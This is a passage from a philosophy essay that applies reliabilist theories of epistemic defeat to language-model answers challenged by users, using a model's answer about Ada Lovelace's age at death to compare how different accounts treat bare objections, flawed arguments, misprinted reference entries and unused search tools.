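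A model that cannot check its reliability may still be able to recheck its answer. It can write out the two dates, subtract the years, and notice that the birthday had not yet passed. It can do this whether or not it knows how reliable it is. But knowing its reliability would not enable it to recheck. If the developer told the model that it was right 95 per cent of the time, it still could not tell from that whether 36 was one of its mistakes.

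Graham and Lyons's account requires only the second ability. Their definition of a warrant requires an available process of the right sort, but the believer doesn't have to know how reliable that process is. The process can use only the believer's current states. For a model, these would presumably be whatever training has stored in it and the text of the conversation so far.

The definition also suits the functional view, because the output need not become a belief. But Graham and Lyons suggest that the output may have to be something like a belief or an assertion, since a process that produced a desire would not defeat anything. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that models assert nothing, this requirement might exclude everything a model produces, leaving only the user's beliefs to be defeated.

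On this account, availability comes in degrees. A model with room to write out its working has the recheck more fully available than one that must answer in a single word. Graham and Lyons also suggest that power, in Goldman's sense, may matter to defeat. A process's power is the share of questions it answers correctly, whereas its reliability is the share of its answers that are true. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's answers are right, and a recheck catches a third of the wrong ones and never marks a right one as wrong. Any error the recheck finds is real, but when it finds none, the chance that the answer is right rises only to about 97 per cent.

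A recheck is also a weaker test of some parts of an answer than of others. Writing out the dates will expose a careless subtraction but not a wrongly recalled year of birth, because the model will probably recall the same wrong year again.

### Three objections to the same answer

The user might reply in any of these ways:

- He writes only "That's wrong."
- He writes "That's wrong, because 1852 minus 1815 is 37."
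- He has the application fetch Lovelace's entry from a scholarly biographical dictionary, which nearly always gets dates right. A misprint puts her birth in 1814, which would have made her 37.

All three are misleading, since she was 36. The table gives each account's verdict on a model that keeps its answer and doesn't start treating it as unsound. The verdicts rest on two assumptions. The first is that users reply with a bare "That's wrong" to about 19 per cent of correct answers and 24 per cent of wrong ones, the rates Huang found for real users whose claims the assistant had disputed. About 94 per cent of the answers that drew this reply would then be correct. The second is that one dictionary entry in 1,000 misstates a date, so only about 2 per cent of the answers that conflict with an entry would be correct.

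| Account | "That's wrong" | The subtraction | The dictionary entry | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARP | not defeated, unless the model is deferential | not defeated, unless the model is deferential | defeated | Believing the dictionary is a reliable process that would end the answer. Believing bare objections is not reliable, and subtracting years gives the right age only about half the time. |
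| Warrant account | not defeated | not defeated | defeated | Only the dictionary gives a reliable process something to work on that contradicts the answer. |
| Global Reliabilism | not defeated | not defeated, if the model checked the reason | defeated | Most answers that survive a bare objection or a failed argument are true. Hardly any that conflict with the dictionary are. |
| Bergmann | not defeated | not defeated | not defeated | The model doesn't take its answer to be defeated. |
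| Lackey | not defeated | not defeated | defeated | Only the dictionary entry is evidence on which the model ought to doubt its answer. |
| Goldberg | not defeated | not defeated | defeated | Any recheck that the user was entitled to expect would have supported 36. The dictionary entry is evidence the model already has. |
| Deniers of defeat | not defeated | not defeated | not defeated | An answer that was safe from error stays safe, provided that the model couldn't easily have switched to a wrong one. |

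In the subtraction example, everything the user says in support of his objection is true. The person's birth and death years do differ by 37. But her age at death equals that difference only if she had already had her birthday in the year she died, which is true of about half of people. Inferring her age from the difference is therefore too unreliable to warrant the answer 37, and the model can recognize this without knowing anything about the user.

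All seven accounts imply that the bare objection does not defeat the answer, but ARP implies this only for some models. A deferential model is very good at working out what a user thinks, and it withdraws its answer when it finds that the user disagrees. Suppose that on this occasion it repeats its answer without taking in the user's message. A reliable process was available that would have led it to withdraw the answer, so ARP implies that the answer is defeated. ARP likewise implies that Harry loses his justified belief about the tree, because he could have predicted what Unger would advise. A tendency to please users shouldn't make "That's wrong" better evidence about Lovelace, and the warrant account avoids this result because the process outputs a claim about the user's opinion.

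Bergmann's verdicts are hard to accept on the functional reading, because if keeping an answer without qualms is enough to protect it, developers could make every answer immune to defeat by training away the qualms. Read literally, his condition concerns what a believer consciously takes to be the case, so if models aren't conscious, nothing could ever defeat a model's answer. Lackey's verdict on the dictionary is also awkward if read literally, since it implies that a model can be obligated to doubt something. Someone who thinks models have no obligations could restate the verdict as a standard that developers ought to train models to meet.

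Those who deny defeat face a difficulty with models that they don't face with people. Lasonen Aarnio argued that Suzy, who ignores a warning about the light, merely keeps a belief and so runs no new risk of error. A model doesn't keep an answer in that sense. It generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its earlier answer of 36 and the user's objection. We can also rerun the conversation. If a hundred reruns all gave 36, the answer would look safe. If thirty of them gave 37, the model could easily have been wrong, and those who deny defeat should conclude that even the bare objection had destroyed the model's knowledge.

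None of this requires the model to know the dictionary's error rate. But it would be strange to say a model has a process for trusting good sources if it treats all sources alike. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with supporting passages, some from an authoritative source and others from an individual or an anonymous online post. Both models reported more confidence with the better evidence, though their accuracy did not always improve. Other passages reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. These raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73 to 88 per cent, while its stated confidence fell from about 93 to 90. It apparently took the answer from these passages without treating them as good support.

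These are old models, and the passages about sources all favoured the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show how a current model would weigh a good source against its own answer. It does suggest that a model's statements about a source may not match how it uses the source.

### Models that never yield and models that always do

Suppose training has made a model keep its first answer whatever anyone says. It responds correctly to the bare objection and the subtraction, although for no good reason, and it ignores the dictionary entry. If it could have used the entry in other circumstances, it resembles Clarence, who can believe testimony but won't believe Victor. If it couldn't have, it doesn't resemble him.

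We can test this by putting the misprinted entry in the conversation before the question instead of after the answer. If the model then gives Lovelace's age as 37, it has a general ability to take facts from a trustworthy text, and its training blocks that ability only after it has given an answer. That would put the model in Clarence's position. The dictionary entry would then defeat its original answer on the broad reading of "available", which counts a process as available even if something prevents the believer from using it.

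If the model still says 36, it might be more like the man who never learned to take anybody's word, and the warrant account would then imply that nothing anyone tells it could defeat its answers. Or it might simply give more weight to its own memory on this question, so the test would have to be repeated with facts it has no view about. Hardly any model in use could fail that wider test, because a model that took nothing from the text in front of it couldn't answer questions about a document, so nearly all stubborn models are like Clarence. Global Reliabilism counts against both kinds of model without the test, since few answers that conflict with the dictionary are true, whatever the reason for keeping them.

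A model that always yields has the opposite problem. It treats every objection as correct, but on the assumed figures a bare "That's wrong" is correct about 6 per cent of the time. Yielding to such objections is therefore unreliable, so the objection gives the model no warrant to drop 36. The answer is undefeated and still justified when the model abandons it.

The model that always yields will sometimes yield to a good source, and the dictionary entry does give it a warrant for 37. But Graham and Lyons point out that on John Pollock's view of defeat, which they adapt, justification that a person merely has available can reduce the justification of a belief she holds, but can't increase it unless she bases the belief on it. The model would have said 37 if the user had merely insisted on it, so its new answer is based on a habit of agreeing and is unjustified, even though a good source supports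 it.

DeVilling reports an exchange from October 2024 in which a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and the model gave it to the minute. The user asked whether it was sure and pointed out that it had no access to real-time information. The model agreed, apologised and withdrew the answer. The user's remark was an excellent undercutting defeater, so the model was right to withdraw. But the exchange doesn't show whether the model was responding to the reason the user gave. To find out, one would have to make the same remark to a model with a working clock and see whether it also apologised.

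A model can also yield by suspending judgment and saying only that it isn't sure. It then gives no wrong answers after objections, just as Harry's habit of following Unger never gives him a false belief. Requiring beliefs to be reliable doesn't limit how many a person may drop. *Reliabilism and Defeat* credits comparative theories such as Goldman's with explaining what is wrong with suspending judgment despite excellent evidence. On these theories, someone who does so has done worse than she could have, because believing would have made her more accurate on average. A reliabilist therefore needs to compare the available responses to explain what is wrong with a model that backs down from everything, even if she doesn't use that comparison to explain defeat.

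Besides yielding or refusing, the model can change how confidently it states its answer. DeVilling distinguishes calibration from humility. For a calibrated model, 70 per cent of the answers it holds with 70 per cent confidence are right, but it still misleads people if it states them all flatly. DeVilling proposes direct statements above about 90 per cent confidence, qualified ones in the middle, and open uncertainty below 60. By that standard, after a bare objection the model can still say plainly that Lovelace was 36. Given the dictionary entry, it should say that the entry implies 37 and that its own recollection of the year of birth differs. This approach requires the model to revise its confidence sensibly, but the measures of confidence that work best before an objection work less well after one.

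### Should the model have searched?

Now suppose that nobody fetches the dictionary entry, and the model has a search tool that would have found it but doesn't use it. For Graham and Lyons, an unused search engine must be like the unopened encyclopaedia, so the entry gives the model no warrant. ARP gives the same result because Goldman excludes gathering new evidence. Once the tool has returned a page, the text is part of the conversation and can defeat an answer even if the model ignores it in its reply.

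*Reliabilism and Defeat* gives a defender of ARP a good reason to keep the exclusion for models, even though a search takes a second and costs almost nothing. It objects that comparative theories make justification depend on being as reliable as one can, when being reliable enough should do. If searching counted as an available process, a model's well-founded answer would be defeated whenever a page on the internet, right or wrong, would have changed it.

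Goldberg would ask whether anyone was entitled to expect the model to search. A user may expect a search because he would have done one himself, but that doesn't entitle him to it. If a company advertises that its assistant consults current sources before every answer, its users can fairly complain when it doesn't. The operator of a medical service may instruct the model to check a drug database, which creates an expectation that patients don't know about. And a user who objects might be entitled to expect a search from then on, since "That's wrong" is partly a request to look again.

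Goldberg also requires the expectation to belong to an established practice with widely acknowledged standards, and people still disagree about the standards for chatbots. Marchal and colleagues call for technical standards and social governance for AI systems that gather and pass on knowledge. If such standards came into force, they could establish the kind of practice Goldberg requires. For now, the case for an entitlement is strongest when the company has made a clear promise.

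Even then, his condition gives the same odd result as it did for the chemist who skipped a required check. If the assistant breaks the promise, the dictionary's misprint makes its correct answer about Lovelace unjustified, but the answer would be justified if the entry were correct.

The better test, as with her unchecked figures, is how often the model is right on each subject when it answers without searching. For the ages of historical figures, the assumed rate is 95 per cent, so the model can answer from memory. For the name of a town's current mayor, the rate will fall as time passes after training, and eventually an answer from memory is no longer justified, whether or not anyone objects or expects a search. For the time of day in Tokyo, memory is useless. We can apply this test without settling who expects what, though people's expectations still matter to whether the company has broken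 its word.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues would object that search tools make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing." That could happen if a model cited pages that didn't support its answers. But we can measure whether searching raises the share of correct answers, and a reliabilist would count an increase as an improvement in justification, however the text was produced.

### Must a model that can't check its reliability give way?

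An internalist may object that the model should give way when a user contradicts it. The model cannot check whether it is right 95 per cent of the time or 40, so on this view it has no evidence of its own reliability to weigh against the user's objection.

The problem with this argument is that the model couldn't check its reliability before the user objected either. If that makes its answer unjustified, the model shouldn't have answered in the first place, and the objection changes nothing. If it doesn't, the internalist has to explain why it does once a stranger objects without giving a reason. The model can't check the user's reliability either, so it has no more right to adopt his view than to keep its own.

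The remaining option is to suspend judgment after every objection. At the assumed rates, this policy would withdraw about 180 correct answers and 12 wrong ones out of every 1,000. It would also let any user make the model withdraw any answer by typing "That's wrong". Internalists such as Fumerton don't require this policy, because they want some positive reason to trust an objector before the disagreement counts.

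An internalist can also allow that a recheck supplies the access the model lacked. Once the model has written out the dates and noted the birthday, its grounds for answering 36 are on the page. If a model can have access to its grounds at all, this should meet the weak requirement, on which a believer must be able to become aware of some essential part of what justifies her belief. It doesn't meet the strong requirement, because the model can't show that it remembers dates reliably, though few people could show that about themselves.

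The internalist is right about some cases. If the model's instructions include a warning that it often gets dates of birth wrong, it already has a defeater, and it should withdraw its answer or search when a user objects to a date. This holds even though the warning comes from someone else and the model can't confirm it.

A model with a reliable process need not give way to most bare objections. At Huang's rates, "That's wrong" can lower an answer's chance of being correct below 70 per cent, Grundmann's illustrative threshold for justification, only if that chance was between 70 and about 75 per cent before the objection. Repetition by the same user adds little, because people who are wrong also repeat themselves.

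But the conclusion fails for the dictionary. A model that kept its answers when such entries contradicted them would be right about one time in fifty, however good its memory is in general. The policy is even worse for a model with a poor memory, which would defend its mistakes just as firmly. Neither model can tell whether its memory is good or poor, just as Nour can't tell by reflection whether she detects racism or imagines it.

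A model differs from Nour in that its developer chooses how it responds to objections and can check its reliability, which the model can't. The developer can ask the model thousands of questions with known answers, have people object to both right and wrong answers, and count how often keeping the answer would have been correct for each subject and each kind of objection. The model could then stand by its arithmetic after a bare objection, look up a drug dose after the same objection, and defer to a laboratory's own record of its measurements. For a reliabilist, the answers it kept could be justified even if nobody had told the model why it treats these subjects differently.
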